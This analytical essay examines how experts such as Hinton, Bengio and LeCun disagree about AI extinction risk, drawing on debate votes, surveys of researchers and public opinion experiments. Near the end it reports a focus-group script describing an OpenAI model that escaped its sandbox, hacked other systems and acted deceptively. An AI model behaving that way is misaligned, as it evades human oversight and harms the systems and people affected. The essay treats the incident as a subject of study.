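|---|---|---|
| Before the debate | 67% | 33% |
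| After, as first announced | 61% | 39% |
| After, final count | 64% | 36% |

Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) records a 3-point swing toward LeCun and Mitchell, who won because the series awards victory to the side that gains support. Nearly two-thirds of the voters still agreed with Bengio and Tegmark.

The result is weak evidence that anyone changed their mind. According to von Wendt (2023), in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, the voting system failed at the end and the organisers collected the second vote by email. Nobody outside the organisation knows how many people replied, or whether the losing side's supporters were less likely to reply. Even if each vote had sampled 1,000 people at random, chance alone could easily have produced a difference of 3 points.

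Munk Debates (2023) said in a later notice that only 3 percent of the audience had changed their opinions. That misreads the result, because the 3-point swing is a net change. If 13 percent had moved one way and 10 percent the other, the swing would still be 3 points. Before the debate, 92 percent had said they were willing to change their minds.

The motion was also vague. People could vote for it whether they thought the danger had a 1 percent chance or was almost certain. And people who go to such events are not typical. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes an audience at Harvard whose median estimate of the risk before hearing the speakers was between 40 and 60 percent. The median among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 was 5 percent.

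The speakers' positions are more informative than the votes. Von Wendt, who admits to being heavily biased towards Bengio and Tegmark, lists them in a table. Mitchell thought that AI would remain below human level for a long time and that talk of extinction distracted people from present harms. Meta's Joelle Pineau also complained to British MPs about this distraction. Unlike Mitchell, his debate partner, LeCun agreed with Bengio that superhuman AI was coming, but he thought people would keep it docile. Von Wendt suspected that this position helped LeCun by making him look like the moderate on the stage.

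Bengio wrote to correct the entry in the table that gave his estimate of existential risk as 10 to 50 percent. He explained that the figure was for superhuman AI and that he got it by asking researchers at a workshop for a show of hands.

### Meta and the employer discount

LeCun submitted his evidence to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence on 19 September 2023 as Meta's chief AI scientist. He described Meta's principles for responsible AI, supported the White House's voluntary commitments, and argued that sharing models openly would make them safer because many more people could test them. He did not mention extinction. In several sentences he stated what "we" at Meta believe, so a senator had good reason to treat the evidence as the company's position as well as his own.

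Listeners could reasonably be suspicious of LeCun's other statements too. He had worked for Meta since 2013, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, also said in June 2023 that superintelligence was not close. Von Wendt was not sure whether LeCun really believed his optimistic claims or made them because of his job. Taylor Owen, who interviewed Bengio for his podcast, named LeCun in a GZERO Media commentary as an example of an executive who might play down the risk.

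Critics used commercial interest to explain why LeCun said AI was safe, and they were at least as suspicious of company leaders, such as Altman, who warned of extinction. Ng called these leaders' fears a weapon for lobbyists. Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging app Signal, said that large technology companies were using a "quasi-religious ideology" to promote their products. British MPs made a similar point about firms that ask for regulation.

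Both explanations can be right, because the companies had different strategies. *AI's future could be 'open-source' or closed* (2023), an Associated Press story in The Star, describes technology companies lobbying on opposite sides of the argument over open models, and cites LeCun's complaint about fearmongering. Government restrictions on open models would hurt Meta, which released models openly, and might help OpenAI, which kept its best models closed. A listener who knows that a speaker works for an AI company therefore also has to ask which policy would suit that company, and whether the speaker joined it because he already favored that policy.

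Hinton's motives were questioned less than LeCun's. Business Insider listed him among the figures Ng might have had in mind, and David Remnick of The New Yorker pointed out that he had made millions from Google, but his resignation usually ended such questions. The resignation does answer the suspicion that Google was influencing what he said in May 2023, but it cannot show that ten years at the company had no effect on his opinions. LeCun's critics would probably not have accepted a resignation as proof that his years at Meta had no effect on his.

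LeCun's departure from Meta in late 2025 provides a partial test of whether he dismissed the danger only to please his employer. If he had, he should have softened his view after leaving, but he did not. An October 2026 article was headlined *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026). In Seoul later that month, he called an AI takeover science fiction and opposed calls to slow development.

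The test is incomplete because LeCun soon acquired a new financial interest. Constantin (2026) reports in *Yann LeCun calls xAI a 'failure', warns of AI bubble* that he was raising $1 billion for his own venture in June 2026. Investors are more likely to back world models if they believe that language models are a dead end, so he has a stake in his argument about what language models lack. Any AI company also has some interest in avoiding strict rules. And he had defended his position in public for years, which makes it embarrassing to abandon. Still, a listener who had discounted his dissent because of Meta should now give it some of that weight back, since one explanation for it has failed.

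Bengio's incentives need a similar check, because his non-profit, LawZero, presumably finds it easier to raise money from people who think AI is dangerous. But he gave his warning two years before he founded it, and his view has been as steady as LeCun's. In November 2026, CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says* reported that he worried society was not ready for what was coming.

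### What surveys of researchers found

Hinton and Bengio disagree with LeCun about AI risk, but the three laureates are a very small sample of AI researchers. *The Epistemic Authority of Deep Learning Pioneers*, a forum essay, recommends giving their opinions more weight than most other people's, but trusting any single expert less on this question than on most other questions. Surveys of the wider field are a better guide to how typical the three men's views are, though only a small share of the researchers contacted reply.

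| | Year of survey or publication | Researchers | Response rate | What they answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | autumn 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | probabilities of extinction or similar disempowerment |
| University College London | June to July 2024 | 4,260 | 7.6% | the one thing that most worried them about AI |
| Field | published 2025 | 111 | about 10% | how far they agreed with nine statements |

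AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, ran the best-known of these surveys. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, contacted people who had published at six leading AI venues. Each respondent saw one of three questions about human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species":

- How likely are future AI advances to cause it? The median was 5 percent and the mean 16.2 percent.
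- How likely is it that people's inability to control advanced AI will cause it? The median was 10 percent and the mean 19.4 percent.
- How likely are AI advances to cause it within 100 years? The median was 5 percent and the mean 14.4 percent.

The means are much higher than the medians because a minority gave very high answers. Depending on the question, between 38 and 51 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. Still, 68 percent thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones.

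The answers are imprecise. Losing control of AI is only one way in which AI could cause extinction, so the second probability cannot be higher than the first, yet it was. Different people answered the two questions, but the groups were random and large. The mention of control probably brought a particular disaster to mind. Grace and colleagues acknowledge this kind of problem, citing an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the researchers asked. They also note that their respondents are experts in AI, not in forecasting.

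In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) object to asking researchers for the probability of extinction. They say this treats researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future, hides their uncertainty, and leaves no room for other worries. They add that AI Impacts focuses on existential risk. Their own survey, at University College London, asked the open question "What one thing most worries you about AI?"

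The researchers sorted 3,718 written answers into categories. Malicious use was the most common at 10.6 percent, followed by misuse, misinformation and the effect on jobs. Existential risk accounted for 3.4 percent, less than hype at 5.1 percent. Another 4.0 percent fell under "alignment and control", the problem of making AI do what people want. Much of Hinton's and Bengio's concern would fit there, so 3.4 percent understates how many respondents share it. The two categories together cover at most 7.4 percent of answers, since some answers counted under both.

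This survey also has weaknesses. Its response rate counts everyone who started the questionnaire, but the researchers analysed answers from only 4,260 people, about 4 percent of those invited. The sample came from people who had written papers posted online, including scientists in other fields who only apply AI and social scientists who study it. The questionnaire was only in English. O'Donovan and colleagues present their result as a corrective to the attention existential risk receives, so they are no more neutral than AI Impacts.

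### How 5 percent and 3 percent can both be right

The two surveys measured different things. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 5 percent chance that AI will eventually cause human extinction and a 95 percent chance that criminals will use it for fraud within a year. She will say 5 percent if asked for the probability of extinction, but if asked what worries her most, she may well say fraud, because it is nearly certain and would happen soon. If every researcher answered this way, the median in the AI Impacts survey would be 5 percent, and nobody in the London survey would name extinction.

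That removes the contradiction, but someone who believed there was a 5 percent chance that everyone dies might still be expected to mention it before fraud. People accept far less risk from aircraft or medicines. Some researchers may think the danger is too distant to worry about, as Hinton did in 2015. Others may have had in mind a loss of human power that falls short of death, which the AI Impacts question also included. And some probably wrote "5 percent" because they were asked for a number, without holding any belief that would affect what they do.

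Bengio relies on the 5 percent figure in his 2024 essay. Critics accuse people like him of making Pascal's wager, the argument that an infinite loss deserves attention however unlikely it is. He replies that 5 percent is not a tiny probability. He is right to trust the number only "to some extent", as he would trust economists' long-term predictions, and not to think it enough to decide policy.

In an interview reported by Fortune, Hinton said the chance that AI takes over is very likely above 1 percent and below 99, and that "pretty much all the experts" can agree on this. LeCun disagrees, and put the chance below 1 percent in a 2023 post. Many experts would probably accept Hinton's range, but it is so wide that it covers both mild concern and despair.

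### Why researchers disagree

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, looked for the beliefs behind experts' differing risk estimates. His 111 respondents tended to fall into two groups. One group saw AI as a controllable tool that people could switch off if it misbehaved. The other saw future AI as an agent that would develop drives of its own. LeCun's arguments fit the first view, and Hinton's fit the second.

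Among respondents, 77 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43 percent thought such risks were generally overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both statements. The two views are compatible, since a person can take a danger seriously and still think that others exaggerate it.

Field suggests that some sceptics do not know the arguments. Sixty-three percent had never heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that very different goals lead to the same subgoals, or had heard only the name. Among people who knew the term "scalable oversight", which refers to methods of supervising AI that outperforms people, 15 percent thought we could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41 percent of those less familiar with the term.

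The evidence for his explanation is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the claim that risks are overstated was only 0.23, which accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in answers. Causation could also run the other way, because people who worry about AI are more likely to read about its dangers. Most of the safety researchers in his sample came from the same fellowship programme that funded the study. The short texts given to respondents, including one by Stuart Russell, barely changed their opinions. Ignorance is also a poor explanation for LeCun's dissent, because he had debated these ideas with Bengio many times.

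Newer surveys, summarised by O'Donovan and colleagues, support parts of both sides' case. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence surveyed 475 people, and 76 percent thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AI as general as human intelligence. In a 2025 study of 2,352 scientists by Bao and colleagues, which had a response rate of 8 percent, the largest group, 41 percent, expected both high risks and high benefits. The Pew Research Center surveyed 1,013 AI experts for a 2025 report and found them more optimistic than the public, though both groups wanted more regulation.

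LeCun's arguments therefore have different amounts of support:

- On the limits of language models, most researchers agreed with him, at least before the progress in mathematics and software that he now concedes.
- On whether AI will seek power, they were divided. Half of Field's respondents expected advanced AI to develop drives for self-preservation and control. In the AI Impacts survey, the median respondent thought it less than an even chance that any leading AI system in 2043 would act to gain power.
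- On safety engineering, most were less confident than he is. More than half of those AI Impacts asked considered Russell's version of the alignment problem harder than other problems in AI, and 70 percent wanted society to give safety research more priority.
- On open research, most of the researchers in the London survey wanted advanced models to be open-source, and most thought industry had too much influence over research priorities.

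### What the warnings did to researchers' opinions

AI Impacts had also run its survey in 2022, about 14 months earlier and before ChatGPT's release, so Grace and colleagues can compare answers from before and after the spring of 2023. The median answers to the two extinction questions asked both times stayed at 5 and 10 percent, and the means hardly changed. On a more general question about the long-run effects of human-level AI, the share of respondents who gave at least a 10 percent chance to an extremely bad outcome fell from 48 to 38 percent.

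Between 2022 and 2023, the date by which respondents gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047. Hinton and Bengio shortened their own forecasts by more in 2023 and became alarmed, while the respondents were on average no more alarmed than before.

Researchers' estimates of extinction risk did not rise after the warnings, as they should have if researchers had treated the warnings as strong new evidence. This is some of the best evidence against the idea that the two laureates persuaded their profession. The comparison is limited because only 149 people answered the first extinction question in 2022 and the later survey covered more venues. The warnings might also have raised concern while something else lowered it. But the result fits better with the idea that the warnings gave researchers social cover to express concern, since the 2022 median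 of 5 percent means that much of the concern existed before either laureate spoke out.

### Whether "two against one" was false balance

The two-to-one split among the laureates is not a reliable guide to how experts as a whole divided. LeCun's estimate of below 1 percent and Hinton's talk of 50 percent are both far from the median expert estimate. In the AI Impacts survey, one respondent in ten put at least a 25 percent chance on an extremely bad outcome. LeCun called Hinton and Bengio "singular" exceptions, which was wrong if agreeing with them only requires giving the danger a substantial probability, but closer to the truth if it requires making extinction one's main concern.

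False balance means giving two sides equal room when expert opinion is not evenly divided, so whether it occurred depends on the question a journalist was asking. Between 38 and 51 percent of researchers put the risk at 10 percent or more, so an article on whether the danger is that large could fairly give Hinton and LeCun the same space. An article on whether anyone should study the danger gave LeCun's "preposterously ridiculous" too much weight if it presented the phrase as the view of half the field, because large majorities wanted more safety research and thought researchers should be concerned. An article on what AI researchers worry about most would have exaggerated their concern about extinction even if it mentioned LeCun, because few researchers ranked extinction first.

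If Anyone Builds It, the website of a book that argues AI could kill everyone, acknowledges that scientists have no consensus and advises readers to compare the arguments for themselves. A reporter with room for one more guest would have done well to add a researcher whose views were near the middle of the surveys. That researcher might have put the risk at 5 percent, asked for more safety research, and talked mainly about fraud and disinformation.

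## Experiments and polls on whether the messenger matters

Nobody seems to have published an experiment on whether Hinton's name makes a warning more persuasive, though one would be easy to run. Researchers could show everyone the same sentence about extinction, attribute it to Hinton for some people, to Musk for others and to nobody for the rest, and compare the responses. The existing studies changed the kind of speaker, the topic or the message itself, so they are only indirect evidence about the laureates. They also tested members of the public, while the permission claim is mainly about journalists and officials. In most of these studies, people responded more to the content of a message than to its source.

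### Changing the source of a message about AI

The closest experiment was about AI's effect on the environment. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, recruited 2,142 Americans and gave most of them a short text that was either favourable, about how AI can save energy in buildings, or unfavourable, about how much electricity AI uses. Some participants read that the text came from a scientist, and others that it came from a news outlet. A control group read nothing. Everyone then rated the effect they expected AI to have on the environment, from −100 (negative) to 100 (positive).

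| Text | Difference from control group, scientist as source | Difference from control group, news outlet as source |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable | +20.4 | +20.7 |
| Unfavourable | −28.4 | −30.4 |

The content of the text moved people by 20 to 30 points, and changing the source moved them by 2 points at most. The researchers also asked about regulation, subsidies and household appliances. The source mattered for only one answer, about refrigerators, and with so many questions one such result could easily be chance.

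However, an unnamed scientist who had given nothing up and reversed no opinion is a poor substitute for Hinton. The news outlet was also reporting scientists' findings, so both versions had some scientific authority. Discussing electricity use carries little risk of ridicule, so the experiment could not measure social cover.

In April 2023, before Hinton left Google, the polling company YouGov asked 1,000 Americans whether they would support a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. To test the effect of a large group of signatories, it randomly gave each person one of three wordings. Support was 57 percent when the question mentioned no letter and 61 percent when it mentioned that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed a letter citing "profound risks to society and humanity". With about 333 people in each group, chance could easily produce a 4-point difference. Even if the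 difference is real, people may have responded to the risks cited in the question rather than to the people who signed the letter.

An appeal to experts did even worse in an informal poll described in AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*. About 500 Americans estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause human extinction or substantially disempower humanity, both before and after reading one of eleven arguments. Estimates rose by 1.3 percentage points on average. The argument from expert opinion was the least effective at raising estimates, behind even a control argument about AI producing music.

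The wording probably explains much of this. The argument gave 5 percent as an example of the probability that experts assign to extinction, but participants' initial estimates had a median of 11 percent and an average of 24 percent. One reader of the results suggested that people may have moved towards the experts' number, which for most of them meant lowering their estimates. If so, they did listen to experts. A version that quoted Hinton's "50 percent" might have raised their estimates, but the poll did not test one. The answers were also very noisy. Participants rated the music argument among the most compelling, although it gave no reason to fear extinction.

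### News reports and public awareness

In April 2023, the Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that tries to raise public awareness of such risks, tested whether real news items made people more aware of AI as an extinction risk. It recruited 350 Americans online and showed each item to 50 of them. Before and after seeing the item, participants listed three events that might cause human extinction within a century. The researchers counted a participant's awareness as having risen if AI was new to the second list or ranked higher than on the first.

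Awareness rose for 52 percent of those who read an item from The Economist, and for 48 percent of those who saw items from CNBC, CNN or Time (an essay by Yudkowsky). The figure was around 30 percent for two Fox News items. More than 80 percent of participants had some trust in the other four outlets, compared with 55 to 62 percent for Fox News. The researchers concluded that reputable sources are more effective, and suggested that the well-known people and professors in some of the items may also have helped.

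The items also differed in their arguments and length, though, and longer articles tended to do better. Time published two of the items. Yudkowsky's essay raised the average estimate of the probability of extinction by 11 percentage points, while one by Barten and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy raised it by about 4, so the outlet's reputation cannot explain the difference. The Fox News video raised it by about 8, roughly as much as the item from The Economist. With only 50 people per item, the awareness percentages are uncertain by about 14 points either way.

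The study also had no control group. Someone who has just read about AI and extinction and is then asked again to list causes of extinction will probably guess what the researchers are interested in. The study therefore partly measures whether people remember what they read.

The Observatory had run a similar study in December 2022, in which a CNN video did especially well. One reader suggested that it did well because it featured Stephen Hawking, who had a reputation for genius. Another replied that most of the video was an interview with James Barrat, a documentary film-maker, and that a CNBC article mostly about Hawking had unremarkable effects. This is one of the few comparisons involving a world-famous scientist, and his name did not obviously help. But the groups were again small, and the video and the article differed in many other ways.

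A longer presentation by less famous people may change opinions. In March 2026, Nate Soares, a researcher at MIRI, and a Harvard physicist surveyed people before and after a Harvard event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book Soares co-wrote. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the median estimate of the risk rose from 50 to 70 percent among the 89 people who answered both times. These people had chosen to attend, the survey had no comparison group, and Soares had an obvious interest in the result.

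The answers people gave before seeing any news item are better evidence of when public awareness changed. The share who listed AI as a possible cause of extinction rose from 6.9 percent in December 2022 to 12.3 percent in April 2023. This is an increase of 78 percent. The Observatory reports growth of 178 percent, which is the later figure as a percentage of the earlier one. Like much of the worry in the Monmouth polls, the increase came before Hinton left Google. The researchers thought coverage of ChatGPT might have caused it.

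The Existential Risk Observatory has since repeated the question and gives the whole series in *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*.

| Survey | Share who listed AI | Average rise since the previous survey, in points per month |
|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 7% | |
| April 2023 | 12% | 1.3 |
| April 2024 | 15% | 0.3 |
| December 2025 | 24% | 0.5 |
| Later in 2026 | 34% | at least 0.8 |

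Awareness rose more slowly in the year after May 2023 than in any other period in the table, though it should have risen faster if Hinton and Bengio had alarmed the public. The Observatory attributes the jump in 2026 to faster progress in AI and a summer of news about "rogue" AI systems.

The series cannot rule out an effect. Each survey had about 300 participants, so the true change between April 2023 and April 2024 could have been anything from nothing to about 8 points. A jump in May 2023 could also have faded before the next survey. Otto, who posted the December 2025 result for the Observatory, called the method rough and noted that some participants did not take the questions seriously. Even so, a large and lasting change caused by the two laureates should have been visible.

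### A campaigner who changed sides

Mark Lynas, a British environmentalist, helped lead the movement against genetically modified (GM) crops, and then told a farming conference in Oxford in 2013 that he had been wrong. His case resembles Hinton's because he publicly turned against a position he had been known for. Lyons, Hasell and colleagues, in *Conversion Messages and Attitude Change* (2019), used video of his speech to find out why such a message might persuade people. They showed 727 American adults one of three excerpts:

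- In the advocacy excerpt (90 seconds), Lynas gave the case for GM crops. He said, for example, that they need less insecticide and benefit farmers in developing countries.
- In the conversion excerpt (83 seconds), he listed his former beliefs, called them myths, and then gave the same case.
- In the explained conversion (195 seconds), he added that he had come to see the movement as anti-science, which did not fit with his own reliance on climate science, and that this had led him to read the research.

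The researchers' two main hypotheses were that a convert might seem more credible, because admitting a mistake is hard, and that his arguments might seem stronger. Participants answered questions about GM food and rated the speaker's credibility and the strength of his arguments on seven-point scales.

Compared with the advocacy excerpt, both conversion excerpts raised the rating of argument strength by 0.28 points. The rating of credibility rose by only 0.02 points for the plain conversion and 0.13 for the explained one, and neither change was statistically significant. To estimate how much each rating contributed to persuasion, the researchers combined the change in the rating with how strongly that rating was associated with attitudes to GM food. For the explained conversion, this gives

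argument strength: 0.28 × 0.53 ≈ 0.15

credibility: 0.13 × 0.05 ≈ 0.01

The effect for argument strength was modest, at about a fifth of a standard deviation on the attitude scale. The researchers concluded that conversion persuades through the apparent strength of the arguments, not the speaker's credibility. Hearing Lynas explain his change of mind made no difference.

Their evidence for this is weaker than it looks. Participants answered the questions about GM food before they rated the arguments, so some may have rated the arguments highly because they already agreed with them. One item they rated was whether an argument had "helped me feel confident about GM crops", which is close to measuring the attitude itself. The conversion excerpts also answered objections, which tends to make a message more persuasive whoever the speaker is. Fifty-four percent of those who saw the advocacy excerpt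 thought Lynas had changed his mind, although he did not mention it, which reduced the contrast between the groups.

If Hinton's reversal worked in the same way, it persuaded people mainly by making his arguments seem stronger, so they had to hear those arguments. Many news reports in May 2023 included few of them and so would have done little to persuade readers.

Older experiments suggest that credibility matters more. Lyons and colleagues cite a 1973 study by Donald Dutton in which listeners trusted "maverick" speakers, who had abandoned a comfortable position on principle, more than speakers who kept to their organisation's line. Listeners also changed their opinions more after hearing the mavericks. In a 1975 study, people thought better of a reformed alcoholic who spoke against drinking than of a lifelong teetotaller. Hinton resembles Dutton's mavericks more than he resembles Lynas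 in one respect, because his departure from Google was a large part of the news.

Lynas's case also differs from Hinton's because Lynas moved towards the scientific consensus and became less worried, while Hinton became more worried about a question on which experts are divided. Lyons and colleagues warn that a speaker who turns against something, or away from a consensus, might have a different effect. Lynas was also a campaigner and writer who had read the research, whereas Hinton had helped to create the technology. An inventor may add more credibility to a warning than a campaigner adds to a reassurance.

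### What happens when experts disagree

Most people who heard Hinton's warning also heard that other experts disagreed. In a survey experiment for *Perceptions of scientific dissent undermine public support for environmental policy*, Aklin and Urpelainen (2014) varied how certain scientists were said to be and found that even modest dissent reduced support for environmental policy. This suggests that LeCun's public disagreement could have weakened support for action on AI risk even if he didn't persuade most people that he was right.

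The AI polls are less consistent. YouGov asked a third group a question that mentioned both the 1,000 technology leaders and critics who thought the letter overstated the risks. In that group, 60 percent supported a pause, compared with 61 percent when the question left out the critics. But in an early round of the AI Impacts poll, the researchers printed counterarguments beneath each argument, and 21 people lowered their estimate of the risk while 7 raised it. When the researchers removed the counterarguments, estimates rose slightly on average. Specific objections, such as LeCun's, may weaken a warning more than a mention of unnamed critics does.

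In *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, Koehler (2016) tested whether journalists can prevent a false impression of disagreement by reporting how many experts are on each side. He told every participant how many experts on a panel favoured each view, and some participants also read comments from two experts who disagreed. Those who read the comments were less able to tell issues on which the experts largely agreed from issues on which they were divided.

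Koehler told the University of Waterloo that he had climate change in mind when he began, but that his studies were about economic issues and film reviews. People may have firmer opinions about AI than about a film they have not seen. In a later, more encouraging study of climate reporting, described by Northwestern University, participants gave less weight to people who deny climate change when they read a statement emphasising the broad agreement among experts.

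These results suggest that readers who saw Hinton and LeCun quoted side by side would have underestimated how many researchers wanted more work on safety, even if the article gave the survey figures. But journalists could not have added a similar statement of agreement about extinction risk, because researchers largely agreed that more safety research was needed but not on how great the danger was.

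### Polls taken before and after the warnings

The best measurement of the public's response in May 2023 comes from two polls by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, each of about 2,400 American adults. The first was in April and the second on 2 and 3 June. Hinton's resignation, Bengio's essay on rogue AIs and the Statement on AI Risk all came between them. Participants in both polls said how much they worried in their daily lives about the negative effects of AI.

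| Level of worry | April 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 27% | 24% |
| A little at most (includes "not at all") | 72% | 68% |
| A fair amount | 21% | 24% |

A randomly chosen person in June had a 52 percent chance of being more worried than a randomly chosen person in April, where 50 percent would mean no change. The increase is small and may be random variation, so the warnings did not make Americans noticeably more anxious. However, the question was not about extinction, and a person can decide that a danger is real without worrying about it every day.

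In April, Rethink Priorities also tested whether people were hiding their opinions. Someone who fears "appearing unhinged" may deny expecting an AI catastrophe but will still say honestly what other people expect. The researchers asked participants to guess what percentage of Americans thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause human extinction within ten years. The average guess was 18 percent, but only 9 percent of participants thought so themselves.

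This result is relevant to the claim that people needed permission to speak because the public, unlike the AI researchers Dan Hendrycks described, overestimated how many others were worried. Most people therefore probably did not feel alone in their concern. The gap could also mean that some participants hid a belief they thought was embarrassing, or that people are bad at guessing percentages, but the researchers could not tell which.

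In June Rethink Priorities showed participants the Statement on AI Risk and estimated that 59 percent of Americans agreed with it and 26 percent disagreed. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100 was 15 percent. The average was 26 percent because a minority gave very high answers, and the most common answer was about 1 percent. AI researchers surveyed that autumn typically answered 5 percent, a third of the public's median, though their question also covered permanent disempowerment. Most people would have become less worried if they had adopted the typical expert's estimate, so Hinton and Bengio could alarm people only because their views were not typical of experts.

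A follow-up survey, Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, asked a new group of people to explain their answers. (CAIS is the Center for AI Safety.) Among the 31 percent who disagreed with the statement, the most common reasons were:

- Other problems matter more, often climate change or the pandemics and nuclear war that the statement itself mentions (36 percent).
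- AI will not cause extinction (23.4 percent).
- AI is not a threat yet (21.6 percent).
- People will keep AI under control (8.8 percent).
- AI has benefits (8.8 percent).

One person recalled writing a research paper in 1984 about how AI would destroy humanity, "and here we are 39 years later". Many people who gave the third reason treated the weakness of current AI as a reason to do nothing now. Hinton and Bengio had changed their minds about this, but the sentence they signed included no forecast, so it could not answer the objection.

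Distrust of the signatories was not among the recurring reasons for disagreeing. More impressive signatories would probably not have persuaded people who thought climate change was more urgent. Only 2.9 percent of those who disagreed mentioned science fiction, so ridicule was not the main obstacle among the public either.

### Trust in AI scientists

The American public trusts AI scientists less than it trusts other scientists, so warnings from AI scientists may carry less weight. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys in which people rated different kinds of scientist from 1 to 5, with 5 being the most favourable.

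| | AI scientists, February 2025 | Climate scientists, November 2023 | Scientists in general, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | 3.65 | 3.83 | 3.91 |
| Trustworthy | 2.97 | 3.62 | 3.56 |
| Share my values | 2.67 | 3.31 | 3.19 |
| Unintended consequences | 2.33 | 2.99 | 2.85 |

People considered AI scientists nearly as competent as climate scientists, but trusted them much less. They especially doubted that AI scientists avoid unintended consequences. If people judged Hinton by the same standards as other AI scientists, his resignation may have helped him more than his Turing Award did, because the public already accepts that AI scientists are competent, and leaving a company to speak freely is evidence of trustworthiness.

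Hinton's warning could also have lowered trust in his own field by telling people that its work might have a terrible unintended consequence. The surveys cannot show whether it did, because the researchers first asked about AI scientists in February 2024, nine months after he left Google. The ratings hardly changed in the following year. It is also unclear whom participants understood "AI scientists" to mean, and some may have been thinking of technology executives.

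Political ideology affected people's views of AI scientists much less than their views of climate scientists. In 2025 it accounted for about 2 percent of the variation in ratings of AI scientists, compared with 31 percent for climate scientists in 2023. "AI has not been politicized in the U.S., at least not yet," lead researcher Dror Walter said in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Perceived More Negatively than Climate Science or Science in General*. A scientist who warned about AI therefore had a better chance of being heard by both conservatives and liberals than one who warned about the climate.

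### Famous names and a real incident

Some campaigners have concluded that warnings from prominent people do not mobilise the public. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages about several dangers of AI on 1,063 people. Existential risk was the least effective theme in every demographic group, and jobs and children were the most effective. The researchers also found that people seldom searched the internet for "AI extinction", even around the time of the pause letter and the Statement on AI Risk. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until late August 2025, when newspapers were reporting suicides linked to chatbots.

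Searches are a poor measure of opinion, since someone can support regulation without looking it up. If a minister read about Hinton and then supported a safety institute, search data would not show it. The researchers also wanted to know which messages would get people to act, which is harder than getting them to take a subject seriously.

In focus groups in the summer of 2026, the research firm Engagious compared the effect of citing famous names with that of citing a real event. It played scripted messages about AI to conservative and liberal men and women, and recorded their reactions as they listened. According to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), participants in the first round, on 28 and 29 July, heard that they should worry about catastrophic risks because Musk, Altman and Amodei had warned of them. Liberals found this fairly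 convincing, but conservatives did not.

For the second round, on 13 and 20 August, Engagious replaced the three names with an account of a recent incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A model made by OpenAI had escaped from its sandbox, hacked others and acted deceptively. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that the story had a "sizable persuasive effect" and that warnings of future dangers no longer seemed like fearmongering.

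The comparison is not a controlled experiment, because Engagious changed other parts of the script between the rounds. It replaced a claim that AI makes people dumber with one that AI is dehumanising, and openly acknowledged that the danger sounds like science fiction. Engagious does not give the number of participants or the size of the effect. No participant heard both the names and the incident. The incident may have persuaded people because it was new to them, whereas Musk has been warning about AI since 2014.

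Musk, Altman and Amodei also run AI companies, so listeners had reason to suspect their motives. Engagious did not test a warning from Hinton or Bengio, and conservatives who distrust technology executives might have reacted differently to a retired scientist. In the first round, participants supported six specific measures, including government testing of AI systems and a "kill switch", whether or not they worried about catastrophe.
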